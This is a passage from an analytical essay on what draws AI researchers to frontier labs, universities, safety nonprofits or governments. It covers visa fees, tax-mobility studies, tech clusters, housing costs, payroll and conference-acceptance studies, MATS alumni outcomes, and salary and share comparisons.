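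Later data may shrink this one-year drop of 80 percent, because the latest arrivals are often the last to appear in records of this sort. If the drop is real, American policy is an obvious possible cause, and the most publicized measure is the fee on new H-1B visas. The H-1B is a temporary visa for skilled workers, and an employer must apply for it on the worker's behalf. The government issues 65,000 a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

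President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas by proclamation in September 2025. Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, and in July an appeals court refused to revive it. The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rule-making, according to the small blog Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). In September 2026 the administration renewed the blocked fee and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners, according to Anderson (2026), *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*. A second federal judge had blocked the fee by 1 October, according to Ramesh (2026), *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*.

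The fee can't explain much of the movement in the data so far. NeurIPS chose its 2025 papers in the same month as the proclamation, so the Carnegie figures reflect where researchers worked before the fee could affect them. Stanford's fall in arrivals also began years earlier. The fee may still have deterred people who would not have had to pay it, because a researcher choosing between Toronto and San Francisco has to guess what the rules will be in three years.

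Visa rules also push some researchers toward labs and others toward safety jobs. A flat visa fee adds a larger percentage to the cost of hiring someone when the salary is lower. If a lab pays a researcher $1 million a year and a nonprofit would pay her $200,000, a $100,000 fee adds 10% to the lab's first-year cost and 50% to the nonprofit's. If such a fee survives in court, nonprofits will have more reason than labs to hire only people who already have the right to work in the country.

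Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, so they can hire a foreign researcher at any time of year, while a company has to enter a lottery and may lose. Researchers who arrived through a university's exemption generally need a place under the limit before they can move to a company on an H-1B. Someone who seems to have turned down a lab's salary for academic freedom may therefore be waiting for the lottery. The most accomplished researchers, many of whom the frontier labs want to hire, can often avoid the limit with an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability".

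### What taxes show about the pull of a place

Visas rarely decide which city a researcher picks within the United States, yet the work is heavily concentrated. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper at NeurIPS 2025 and found that the hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field. Affiliations show where the jobs are, but not why researchers live there. People may live in San Francisco because they like it, because OpenAI is there, or because many others in their field are.

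Changes in tax help to separate these reasons. When a state cuts its income tax, its weather, universities and companies are the same the next day, but a high earner keeps more of her pay. If scientists then move in, the response measures how much money it takes to shift people between places. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, used this idea on American patent records from 1976 to 2010. They followed "star" scientists, meaning those in the top 5 percent by number of patents over the previous ten years, and worked out from the addresses on their patents when they had changed state. With the terms for other taxes left out, the core of their model is

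ln(M / S) = η × [ln(1 − t(d)) − ln(1 − t(o))] + c

M is the number of star scientists who move from state o to state d in a given year, and S is the number who stay in o. The tax rates in the two states are t(d) and t(o), so 1 − t is the share of income that a scientist keeps. The term c covers the lasting features of that pair of states, such as the distance between them or California's climate, so that a state that has always been popular doesn't distort the result. The goal is to estimate η, the percentage change in the ratio of movers to stayers for each 1 percent change in the share of income kept.

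Moretti and Wilson estimate η at about 1.8 in the long run, so if scientists could keep 10 percent more of their income in Texas than before, moves to Texas would rise by about 19 percent relative to the number of people who stay put. That is a large increase, but from a small base, because few star scientists move in any year. Migration changed after taxes did and not before, which supports the view that taxes caused the change.

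Their result for corporate taxes is more relevant to AI. Scientists don't pay a state's corporate tax themselves, yet their moves responded to it about as strongly as to taxes on their pay, with an elasticity of 1.9. The effect appeared among scientists in companies but not among those in universities and government. The most likely explanation is that companies put their laboratories where taxes are low and scientists follow. Employers' decisions therefore account for much of what looks like scientists' preference for a place.

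Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, did the same for countries. They studied inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 onward and focused on "superstars", the top 1 percent by the number and influence of their patents. A country that cuts its top tax rate might also be making other changes that attract inventors, so they compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups experience the same economy, but superstars are much more likely to pay the top rate.

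They estimate that when superstars can keep 1 percent more of their income in a country, the number of foreign superstars working there rises by about 1 percent, while the number of native superstars rises by only about 0.03 percent. Pay has little effect on where people work if they live in their home country, but those who have already left choose among countries partly on pay.

In AI, 89 percent of Americans stay in the United States, and the US citizens in CSET's data cared more about location and family than their foreign classmates did. A public-interest employer with modest salaries should probably have more success hiring people who already call its city home than people deciding where in the world to live. AISI, for example, can offer people from Edinburgh and Cardiff a desk in their home city, which no frontier lab can match.

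Akcigit and colleagues also found that an inventor is less sensitive to a country's taxes when his company does more of its research there. If he moved abroad, he would leave a familiar place and be farther from the centre of the company's work. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to leave San Francisco has the same reason to hesitate, even if the company would let her move to London.

Neither study covers AI researchers, and patent holders are usually further into their careers than people choosing a first job. Tax changes are also small compared with the pay gap between lab and nonprofit offers, so how people respond to losing 5 percent of their income may not reliably predict how they would respond to losing 70 percent.

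### Colleagues in large clusters

Researchers might pay California's taxes and rents because they do better work there. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) found that 70 percent of American inventors in computer science were in ten cities. He then tested whether inventors produce more when more people in their field work in the same city.

Moretti compared the same inventors before and after they moved, rather than simply comparing cities, because ambitious people go to the Bay Area and would have patented a lot anywhere. Inventors who moved to a bigger cluster then produced more patents, and more influential ones, with no sign of an upward trend before the move. The elasticity is about 0.07, so doubling the number of local inventors in a person's field raises that person's output by about 5 percent, and a cluster ten times as large raises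 it by about 17 percent.

Inventors who move usually change jobs too, and the new job might explain any rise in their output. Moretti therefore also studied inventors who stayed put while the cluster around them shrank. Kodak, the photography company, dominated Rochester, New York, and cut its workforce drastically as digital cameras replaced film. Moretti examined Rochester inventors outside photography who did not work for Kodak. They kept the same employers but had fewer skilled people nearby. Between 1996 and 2007, their output fell by about 20 percent relative to that of inventors in other cities.

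Staff at OpenAI and METR have access to the same dinners, reading groups and gossip, so that access doesn't give researchers a reason to choose OpenAI over METR. A government office in Gaithersburg lacks it and may have to make up for that in some other way.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier AI. Patents are public, but the most valuable knowledge at a frontier lab is secret, so a researcher may learn less from people at other organisations nearby than an inventor did in 1995, and more from her own colleagues. If so, the employer matters more and the city less. Safety researchers publish more freely, but they benefit mainly from being near other safety researchers, who are far fewer. One more safety organisation in a city could matter much more to them than 500 more machine-learning engineers.

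### Do people choose the Bay Area or the jobs in it?

Economists can use wages to tell a pleasant city from a productive one. Roback's *Wages, Rents, and the Quality of Life* (1982) points out that both kinds of city are expensive to live in. People accept lower wages to live somewhere pleasant, such as near a beach. Where workers are more productive, companies can afford higher wages, and they have to pay them so that workers can cover the rent. Technology salaries in the Bay Area are among the highest in the country, which suggests that people go there at least as much for the work as for the place.

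In December 2024 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich. OpenAI opened an office in Zurich with them rather than moving them to San Francisco. About half a year later, Meta hired all three. The case shows that the most sought-after researchers can sometimes join a lab without giving up the city they live in. But famous researchers can get terms that others can't, and all three employers were rich companies, so the case is not evidence about safety jobs.

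AI companies behave as though many researchers won't move. Google DeepMind stayed in London after Google bought it in 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding there. If everyone they wanted to hire would move to San Francisco, these companies would have less reason to pay for a second research centre eight time zones away. They also have other reasons to be in London, including American visa rules, access to European customers and good relations with the British government, so the offices are only indirect evidence that researchers are reluctant to move.

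The US and British governments have sought technical staff in San Francisco because too few were willing to live in Washington or London. The US institute for evaluating AI models has offices in both Washington and San Francisco. In May 2024, the British government announced that AISI would open a San Francisco office, partly to draw on the Bay Area's technical staff.

These decisions suggest that many researchers want to stay where they live now, which would explain why labs recruit in London and governments recruit in San Francisco. No survey of AI researchers has asked directly who would refuse to live in the Bay Area. The 2019 survey comes closest. It found that 22 percent of respondents neither lived in the United States nor expected to consider living there. But because it asked about the whole country, it counts someone who would live in Boston but never in San Francisco as attracted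 to the United States.

### Housing costs

The most common practical objection to the Bay Area is the price of a home. In early 2025 the National Association of Realtors put the median price of an existing single-family house at about $2 million in the San Jose area and $1.3 million in the San Francisco area, compared with about $400,000 nationally.

When a lab and a nonprofit are in the same city, the pleasures of the place cancel out of the comparison between them, but the rents do not. If housing costs h dollars a year, what the researcher loses by choosing the lower-paid job B over job A becomes

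u(m + w(A) − h) − u(m + w(B) − h)

where w is now pay after tax, and m is still her other income. Because u flattens as income rises, the same rent hurts more on a small salary than on a large one, and the loss grows as h grows.

Suppose the lab job leaves her $400,000 a year after tax, the nonprofit job leaves her $200,000, and she has no other income. In a cheap city where housing costs $30,000 a year, choosing the nonprofit would cut what she has left to spend from $370,000 to $170,000, or by 54 percent. In a city where housing costs $90,000, it would cut it from $310,000 to $110,000, or by 65 percent. Neither employer has changed, but the nonprofit needs to be considerably more attractive in other ways in the expensive city.

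An expensive city therefore favours whichever employer pays more, even though everyone in it faces the same prices. The effect is strongest for researchers who want a house with room for children, and weakest for those who bought their home years ago or with money from selling lab shares. This gives safety organisations a reason to set up in cheaper cities, or to let people work from them. But they would lose some of the advantages of a large cluster, and their staff would have to move if they later wanted to join a lab.

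London is expensive too, so moving there offers only partial relief from high living costs at best. If AISI published how many applicants chose its desks in Bristol or Edinburgh over London for the same work, the figures would show how much safety researchers value being near the London labs, after accounting for the difference in rent.

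## Career records: from university to industry, and from safety training to a job

The surveys and conference counts described so far leave out what researchers earned. American employers report their workers' pay to the states every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the US Census Bureau holds those reports. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched them to a database of academic papers and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The pay records include researchers who stop publishing once they join a company, whom a count of authors would miss.

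In this study, "industry" means every employer outside universities and colleges, including hospitals and nonprofits as well as companies like Google. A professor who left Berkeley for a safety nonprofit would count as having moved to industry. The data end about a year before ChatGPT came out, when Anthropic was new. They are good evidence about leaving universities, but only indirect evidence about choosing a frontier lab.

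### Earnings in universities and industry

Industry employed 48 percent of AI researchers in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. The number at universities also grew, from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to about 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew twice as fast.

Over the same two decades, pay in industry pulled away from pay in universities, above all for the best paid. These are yearly earnings in 2015 dollars:

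| AI researchers in the United States | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Average woman, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 |
| Average man, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
| 90th percentile, 2021 | $517,000 | $186,000 |
| 99th percentile, 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 |

At the 99th percentile, the pay gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 in 2001 to $1.5 million in 2021. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by only 75 percent. The true gap in AI is probably wider, because the records include company shares only when they count as wages and miss any later rise in their value.

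A professor who left her university could not expect a raise of $1.5 million, though, because the 99th-percentile earners in industry and in universities are different people. Companies may have hired those who could earn the most, which would widen the gap even if nobody's own prospects had changed.

Tracking researchers who change jobs partly avoids this problem. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Both groups were willing to change jobs and could expect a raise from doing so. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen 63 percent relative to those of the other group. For scientists in general, the figure was 23 percent.

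Before the move, the leavers earned about 37 percent less, on average, than the people who later changed universities, probably because many of them were PhD students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the PhD). A 63 percent gain brings them roughly level with that group. So the estimate fits a junior researcher taking her first well-paid job better than it fits a senior professor weighing an offer from Google. It also omits anyone who tried industry and returned to a university within four years, and these people probably liked the change least.

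### Who left, and when

The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40 it rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021, while among those over 40 it only reached 1.1 percent. If the 6.6 and 1.1 percent rates held for ten years, about half of the younger group and about a tenth of the older group would leave.

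Older academics are more likely to have tenure, a house and children at school, so they give up more by moving. But the younger group also includes everyone whose PhD or postdoc contract is ending. They have to find a new job anyway, and taking one at a company doesn't mean they gave up a university career that was open to them.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry. They also get the best offers from both universities and companies, so their departures are better evidence of preferences than those of postdocs who failed to get a faculty job.

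Young academics began moving more often to large, long-established companies in 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their yearly rate of moves to companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate of moves to all other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Part of this shift may come from Google crossing the age threshold when it turned 20 in 2018, but that would not explain why the total rate of departure also rose.

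### What changed besides pay

Pay and departures rose together, which is about as certain as anything in this subject. The payroll records cover over 95 percent of private employment in the United States, and they don't depend on people's memory or willingness to answer a survey. It is much harder to say whether the pay caused the departures.

Access to computing power is the most obvious alternative to pay and amenities as an explanation for moves to industry. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. After that, the best results required more and more chips and data, which large companies had and universities did not. A researcher who wanted to build the most capable systems had to join a company, and she might have done so even without a raise. Pay and amenities at companies rose in the same years, so we can't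 tell from her move alone whether she left for the computing power, the pay or the amenities.

Companies also had more jobs to fill. Suppose that in 2005 a thousand academics wanted to work at Google, which had room for fifty. If Google later made room for five hundred, departures would rise tenfold even if preferences and salaries stayed the same.

High salaries may also result from companies bidding against one another. If Google and Meta both want to hire the same Stanford researcher, Google has to beat Meta's offer, which may be far more than she would need to leave Stanford. So salaries are a poor measure of how much academics needed to be paid to leave.

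But some of the extra pay may make up for what researchers lose. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group. In CSET's survey, AI PhDs ranked the freedom to pursue their own research interests among the things they most want from a job. If they dislike giving up publication, part of the 63 percent is a compensating differential, and fewer would have moved without it.

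The records are consistent with all of these explanations. Unlike the tax changes described earlier, the rise in AI researchers' pay coincided with changes in their work.

Some academics earned money from companies without leaving their universities. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5 percent of academic AI researchers held a second job, up from 9.9 percent in the years before. The real share must be higher, because consulting fees don't appear in the payroll records. These academics keep their tenure, and the pay gap between a university and a company is smaller for them than the table suggests.

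### Accepted and rejected authors

A sharper test would compare two equally able researchers, one of whom received a better offer by chance. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used a conference's decisions to approximate this test in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They matched papers from 89 computer science conferences to online career profiles to get the job histories of about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide.

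The six companies counted as top firms are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Alphabet includes Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not counted. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5 percent were at a top firm three years later and 26 percent were in tenure-track jobs, the university posts that can become permanent. For the class of 2020, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. The shift was at least as large among graduates of the 50 best departments as among other graduates, so companies were not just hiring people whom universities didn't want.

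Writing AI papers predicted a job at a top firm, but that could be because people who want such jobs choose to write AI papers. To address this, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. ICLR publishes every submission, including those it rejects, with the referees' ratings and the final decision. Decisions are predictable for papers with very high or very low ratings, but for papers in the middle they depend a lot on which editor handles the paper. In 2014, NeurIPS had two groups review the same papers, and the second group rejected 60 percent of the papers that the first had accepted.

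The method is called difference-in-differences. Write T for the share of a group that works at a top firm. The estimated effect of acceptance is then

[T(accepted, after) − T(accepted, before)] − [T(rejected, after) − T(rejected, before)]

The second bracket represents what would have happened without an acceptance, for instance because top firms were hiring more people overall. If 9 percent of accepted authors and 5 percent of rejected authors moved to a top firm, the effect would be 4 percentage points.

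This works only if the two groups would otherwise have had parallel careers, and without adjustment they wouldn't have. Referees had rated the accepted authors' papers higher, and more of the accepted authors had previously worked at a top firm. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore estimated each author's probability of acceptance, p, from the ratings, the author's age, sex and education, and the author's earlier jobs and papers. They weighted each rejected author by p/(1 − p), so one with an 80 percent chance of acceptance counts as four authors and one with a 20 percent chance counts as a quarter of an author. They chose the probabilities so that the weighted rejected authors matched the accepted ones on average in all these respects.

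Among people who had not been at a top firm the year before, acceptance raised the share working at one by 2.9 percentage points a year after the conference and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect grew to 9.4 points by the third year for students and postdocs, but was around 2 points for people already employed at universities.

These estimates may be slightly too high. Even after the weighting, the rejected papers were rated 0.38 points lower on average on a ten-point scale, so the accepted authors may still have been a little better. But the approach is far more convincing than comparing people who publish with people who don't, and several ways of matching the authors produced similar estimates.

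Having a paper accepted changes who gets an offer from Google and how good the offer is, but not Google's salaries, computers or location. The rejected authors probably wanted to work at Google about as much as the accepted ones did, yet fewer of them ended up there. This suggests that a good many computer scientists would join a top company if it made them an offer. But an offer combines money, colleagues, computing power and prestige, so the study can't show which of these an author would have moved for.

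Meeting an employer sometimes seems to help researchers get a job there. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to recruit. Among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working for a sponsor within a year by about one percentage point, excluding the six top firms. Miserocchi and colleagues found no such increase for companies that had sponsored the conference only the year before or the year after. The effect is small, but it is relevant to nonprofits and governments, whose recruiters had reached few of CSET's respondents.

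### Men and women

Acceptance affected men's and women's careers differently. Among male students and postdocs, it raised the share at a top firm by 9.4 percentage points after three years and had no effect on their chances of a tenure-track job. Among women, it raised the share in tenure-track jobs by 4 points in the year of the conference and by 7 points in the next two years. Their share at top firms rose by 2.8 points at first, but the gain didn't last.

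One explanation is that universities were trying to hire more women, so an accepted paper brought women better university offers than it brought men. Miserocchi and colleagues lean toward this explanation. The payroll records also support it, since the share of women among AI researchers rose over two decades from 16 to 29 percent in academia, but only from 19 to 23 percent in industry.

Pay is another possible explanation. In the table above, men in industry earn on average 70 percent more than men in universities, but women in industry earn only 47 percent more than women in universities. If women expected a smaller raise from a company, more of them would choose a university even if they cared about money as much as men did. Women may also have valued something about universities more than men did, or liked something about the companies less. The study can't separate these explanations,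 and the exact figures are uncertain because this part of the sample includes only 728 women.

### Moves back to universities

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that more researchers moved from universities to industry than the other way, but that a "non-trivial" number moved back.

The yearly rates that Miserocchi and colleagues report suggest that the computer scientists they studied made roughly 28,000 moves from universities to industry and 12,000 in the opposite direction, or about four moves to universities for every ten to industry. For the six top firms, the ratio was closer to two for every ten. Only about 0.6 percent of the people working at a top firm moved to a university each year.

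Returning to a university doesn't prove that someone values academic freedom more than money, since they may have lost their job or already saved enough. Some people were only on leave. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, took leave to run AI at Google Cloud and later went back to her post. Neither study of job moves includes salaries. The payroll study does, but it reports only that about 70 percent of those who left universities were still in industry within five years.

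### From safety training to a job

None of these records identify people who want to work on AI safety. The closest substitute is data on alumni of fellowships that train people for it. MATS, one of the largest, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or remotely. Its mentors come from labs such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from METR and AISI, so fellows meet employers inside and outside the AI companies.

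Critics have long suspected that such programmes end up training staff for capabilities teams. In 2023 MATS called this and related worries "real and important concerns". If lab pay attracts researchers as strongly as the university records might suggest, we would expect fellows to leave safety work once they have the skills for better-paid work.

Most people who train in AI safety through MATS seem to stay in the field. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 replied. Of those, 49 percent had a job or internship in safety research and another 29 percent were doing safety research independently, for a total of 78 percent. One person reported working on capabilities. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, and it said then that about 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security.

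Clay also found, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, that around 80 percent of fellows were working in AI safety, most of them in nonprofits. He used a different method, reviewing 647 online profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS. When a reader asked how many had gone to frontier labs, he estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at the labs outside their safety teams.

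### How solid the 80 percent is

Seventy-two alumni answered the 2024 survey, a response rate of 46 percent, so about 157 could have replied. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share in safety work would be 36 percent, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90 percent. The true share is surely closer to 90 percent than to 36, but alumni whose job is now training models have less reason to answer a survey from their old safety fellowship. MATS has since analysed a second survey, with 123 replies from the third quarter of 2025, and warns that the results come mainly from engaged and successful alumni.

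Clay's count doesn't depend on replies, but it includes only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. A fellow who has gone into finance may well leave it off. The profiles he counted also include people who were still in a fellowship at the time, and 11 percent of the total had moved from one fellowship to another. Neither group can reasonably be counted as having chosen a career in safety over one at a lab.

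It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Clay says he had no formal definition and was "eyeballing it a bit". MATS let its alumni classify themselves, with confusing results. Three alumni eventually described their work as capabilities, two of them too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Someone else in any of these jobs could easily have classified it differently.

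More than a third of the alumni whom MATS counted as working in safety were independent researchers with no employer. Some had chosen to pursue their own ideas. Others were living on short grants, which one alumnus who had applied for safety jobs for years found "too stressful". The 78 percent in safety work therefore includes people who wanted a job in the field and hadn't got one. About half of all alumni had a safety job or internship.

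A later figure suggests that a larger share of alumni work in capabilities. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by an employee of Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, someone from MATS writes that its career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey implied more than fifty to one. If 80 percent of alumni work in safety, the later ratio puts about 10 percent in capabilities, roughly twice Clay's 4.5 percent. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Clay counted any job at a frontier lab outside a safety team, which could include policy or security, and several of his nine programmes train people for policy or journalism, who would rarely get an offer to build models. But for technically trained fellows, 10 percent is a safer guess than 1.4 percent.

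### Staying in safety at a lab's salary

Even if the 80 percent figure were exact, we could learn little from it about pay, because fellows who join a lab's safety team also count as staying in the field. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join such a team and listed savings among the reasons. The figure could still be 80 percent if every fellow had taken the best-paid offer available.

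The available figures don't show the split between lab safety teams and everyone else. Clay's estimate leaves out the labs' safety staff, and he gives no separate number for them. The 2025 MATS survey asked alumni about their employer, but the published analysis puts most respondents in nearly every cohort under both "AI safety org" and "frontier lab", so the two can't be separated. Some of the percentages also look like coding errors.

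Clay's finding that most of those in safety work are at nonprofits is the best evidence here that people accept less money to do it. If the finding holds, more than 40 percent of all the fellows he traced work for a nonprofit. Few nonprofits can match a lab's total compensation, but it isn't known how many of these fellows had an offer from a lab. Safety organisations are also very selective because they lack senior people to supervise newcomers, according to MATS interviews with 23 managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. With openings scarce everywhere, a fellow may take the first good job offered.

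In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have joined MATS without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. This suggests that many fellows cared a great deal about safety before they arrived, and the 80 percent may reflect who applies to MATS more than what the programme does. But giving up a summer's income is much easier than giving up a lab's salary for a decade, and the alumni answered the survey after the programme had gone well for most of them.

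Surveys of people already in the field can't show how often safety training leads to a safety job. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60 percent put a programme funded by a Coefficient Giving team among their top four influences. People who attended the same programmes and then joined a capabilities team were less likely to be in the sample.

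A proper comparison group would be people who applied to the fellowships and narrowly missed out, like the rejected authors at ICLR. MATS could already form one from its applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and MATS scored applicants, advanced roughly the top 600 to the final stage and made about 120 offers. Following those just above and just below the cut-off for a few years would show how much the fellowship itself keeps people in safety work. Asking both groups which job offers they had turned down, and at what pay, would show how many had chosen a nonprofit over a lab.

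## Pay offered by frontier labs, safety organisations and governments

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimates that an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab now earns roughly $1 million a year in total compensation. The estimate relies on figures for OpenAI researchers at two middle grades from Levels.fyi, a website where technology workers report their pay. The essay puts pay at about $50,000 for AI postdocs and above $30 million for the best-paid lab researchers.

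Salary accounts for surprisingly little of the gap between a lab and a well-funded safety nonprofit. Most of it comes from shares.

### Advertised salaries

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks from its own models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. In September 2026 METR, a nonprofit, advertised a post in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, at $402,048 to $578,583. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post that mocks METR as too close to OpenAI, gives that range. The two jobs are very different, but even the bottom of METR's range is high pay.

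METR's usual pay range for researchers and engineers is $285,548 to $503,116, according to its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). *Member of Technical Staff, Research* specifies that this is base salary and that METR would consider "much higher" pay for very experienced and exceptional people. An earlier version of the research advert gave $250,000 to $450,000, so both ends of the range have risen by more than a tenth.

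In 2025 the ordinary US federal pay scales stopped at $195,200, even in expensive cities and for rare skills. An engineer at CAISI in San Francisco could therefore earn at most about two-thirds of METR's lowest advertised salary.

Britain has partly overcome the limits of its civil service pay scales by paying technical staff at AISI a special allowance on top of a normal salary. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance made up more than half of the top figure. AISI also offered a pension with an employer contribution of almost 29 percent, far more than most private employers pay.

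The EU's AI Office hires technical specialists as contract agents, with basic pay of roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year. They pay a separate EU tax instead of Belgian income tax, and those who move to Brussels from another country usually get an allowance worth 16 percent of basic pay.

| Job | Yearly salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness (2025) | $555,000 | Yes, amount not advertised |
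| METR, cyberforensics (2026) | $402,048–$578,583 | None |
| METR, technical staff (2026) | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
| US government, ordinary scales (2025) | Up to $195,200 | None |
| AISI, technical staff (2025) | £65,000–£145,000 | None |
| EU AI Office, contract agent | About €50,000–€100,000 | None |
| University postdoc, United States | About $50,000 | None |

Professors earn more than postdocs but, as the payroll records showed, much less than their counterparts in industry.

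These figures don't separate safety teams from capabilities teams inside the labs. Epoch AI's $1 million is for OpenAI researchers at a given grade, whatever they work on. The head of preparedness post at least shows that a senior safety job at a lab can come with a large salary and shares. If the labs pay the two kinds of team about equally at ordinary grades, a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety work takes a pay cut only when she changes employer.

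### Why a few researchers earn tens of millions

Epoch AI argues that a small advantage in ability can be enough to explain why one researcher is paid $30 million and a colleague $1 million. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It arises when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly worse people can't do the same job together.

The size of the market matters because a small improvement is worth more when more people use it. Any number of people can watch the same film, but even a better-than-average truck driver delivers one load at a time. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

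AI models resemble films in this respect. ChatGPT has about a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so an improvement to one of them reaches a huge number of people at once. At a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a researcher whose ideas would raise revenue by 1.1 percent is worth $50 million a year more than one whose ideas would raise it by 1 percent, even though she is only a tenth better.

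The lab could save money by hiring several of the cheaper researchers instead, if together they achieved as much as a superstar. Epoch AI thinks they often don't, because computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two.

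That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers have different hunches, so a second very good researcher might well learn from an experiment that the first misread. The more their insights differ, the easier it is to replace a superstar with a team. Epoch AI admits it knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality, so nobody can say how much of the pay gap the superstar effect explains.

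Competition between labs also raises top salaries. If the first company to automate a large part of human work wins most of the profit, even a slightly better chance of being first is worth a lot. Epoch AI cites the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to researchers at OpenAI. Some of those researchers also knew the results of experiments that Meta would otherwise have had to pay for, and some managed large teams.

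Very little of this applies to a nonprofit such as METR. A better test for dangerous behaviour might benefit as many people as a better chatbot, but those people don't pay METR for it. METR can therefore pay a superstar only what donors will give, while a lab can pay her out of the revenue she brings in. The same reasoning suggests that superstar pay is higher in capabilities work than in safety work, even within one lab, because a more capable model is easier to sell.

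### Shares, vesting and stock market listings

Technology companies typically grant new employees shares that vest over four years, meaning that employees gain ownership of part of the grant each month or quarter. Often, nothing vests during the first year. Employees who leave keep the shares that have vested and lose the rest.

An employee granted $2.4 million in shares over four years receives $600,000 worth a year at the original share price. If she leaves after two years, she gives up $1.2 million, or $4.8 million if the share price has quadrupled, which is $2.4 million for each year she would have stayed. Another lab that wants to hire her can offer its own shares to make up the loss, but a nonprofit or a government would have to pay cash.

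Many employees have options instead of shares. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, however much the share is worth by then. If an employee has n unvested options with a fixed price of k, and expects the share price to be P when they vest, leaving costs her about

n × (P − k)

Some Anthropic staff would lose a very large sum by resigning. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average fixed price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the end of the next day, when the shares stood at $88.30, someone with 30,000 unvested options at $2.91 would have lost almost $2.6 million by resigning. A colleague doing the same work, with 30,000 unvested options at $83, would have lost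 about $160,000, plus the chance to gain from a further rise.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. A few hundred early employees raise this mean considerably. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that 600 people hold more than $100 million and up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If so, the typical employee's holdings are closer to $10 million than to $44 million.

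An employee who resigns from Anthropic keeps any shares that have vested, so leaving doesn't mean giving up $44 million. Neither does turning down an offer today, because a new researcher would receive shares at roughly today's price and make a fortune only if the company grows much more. People who turned down Anthropic in 2022 gave up far more than those who turn it down now are likely to, although they couldn't have known it.

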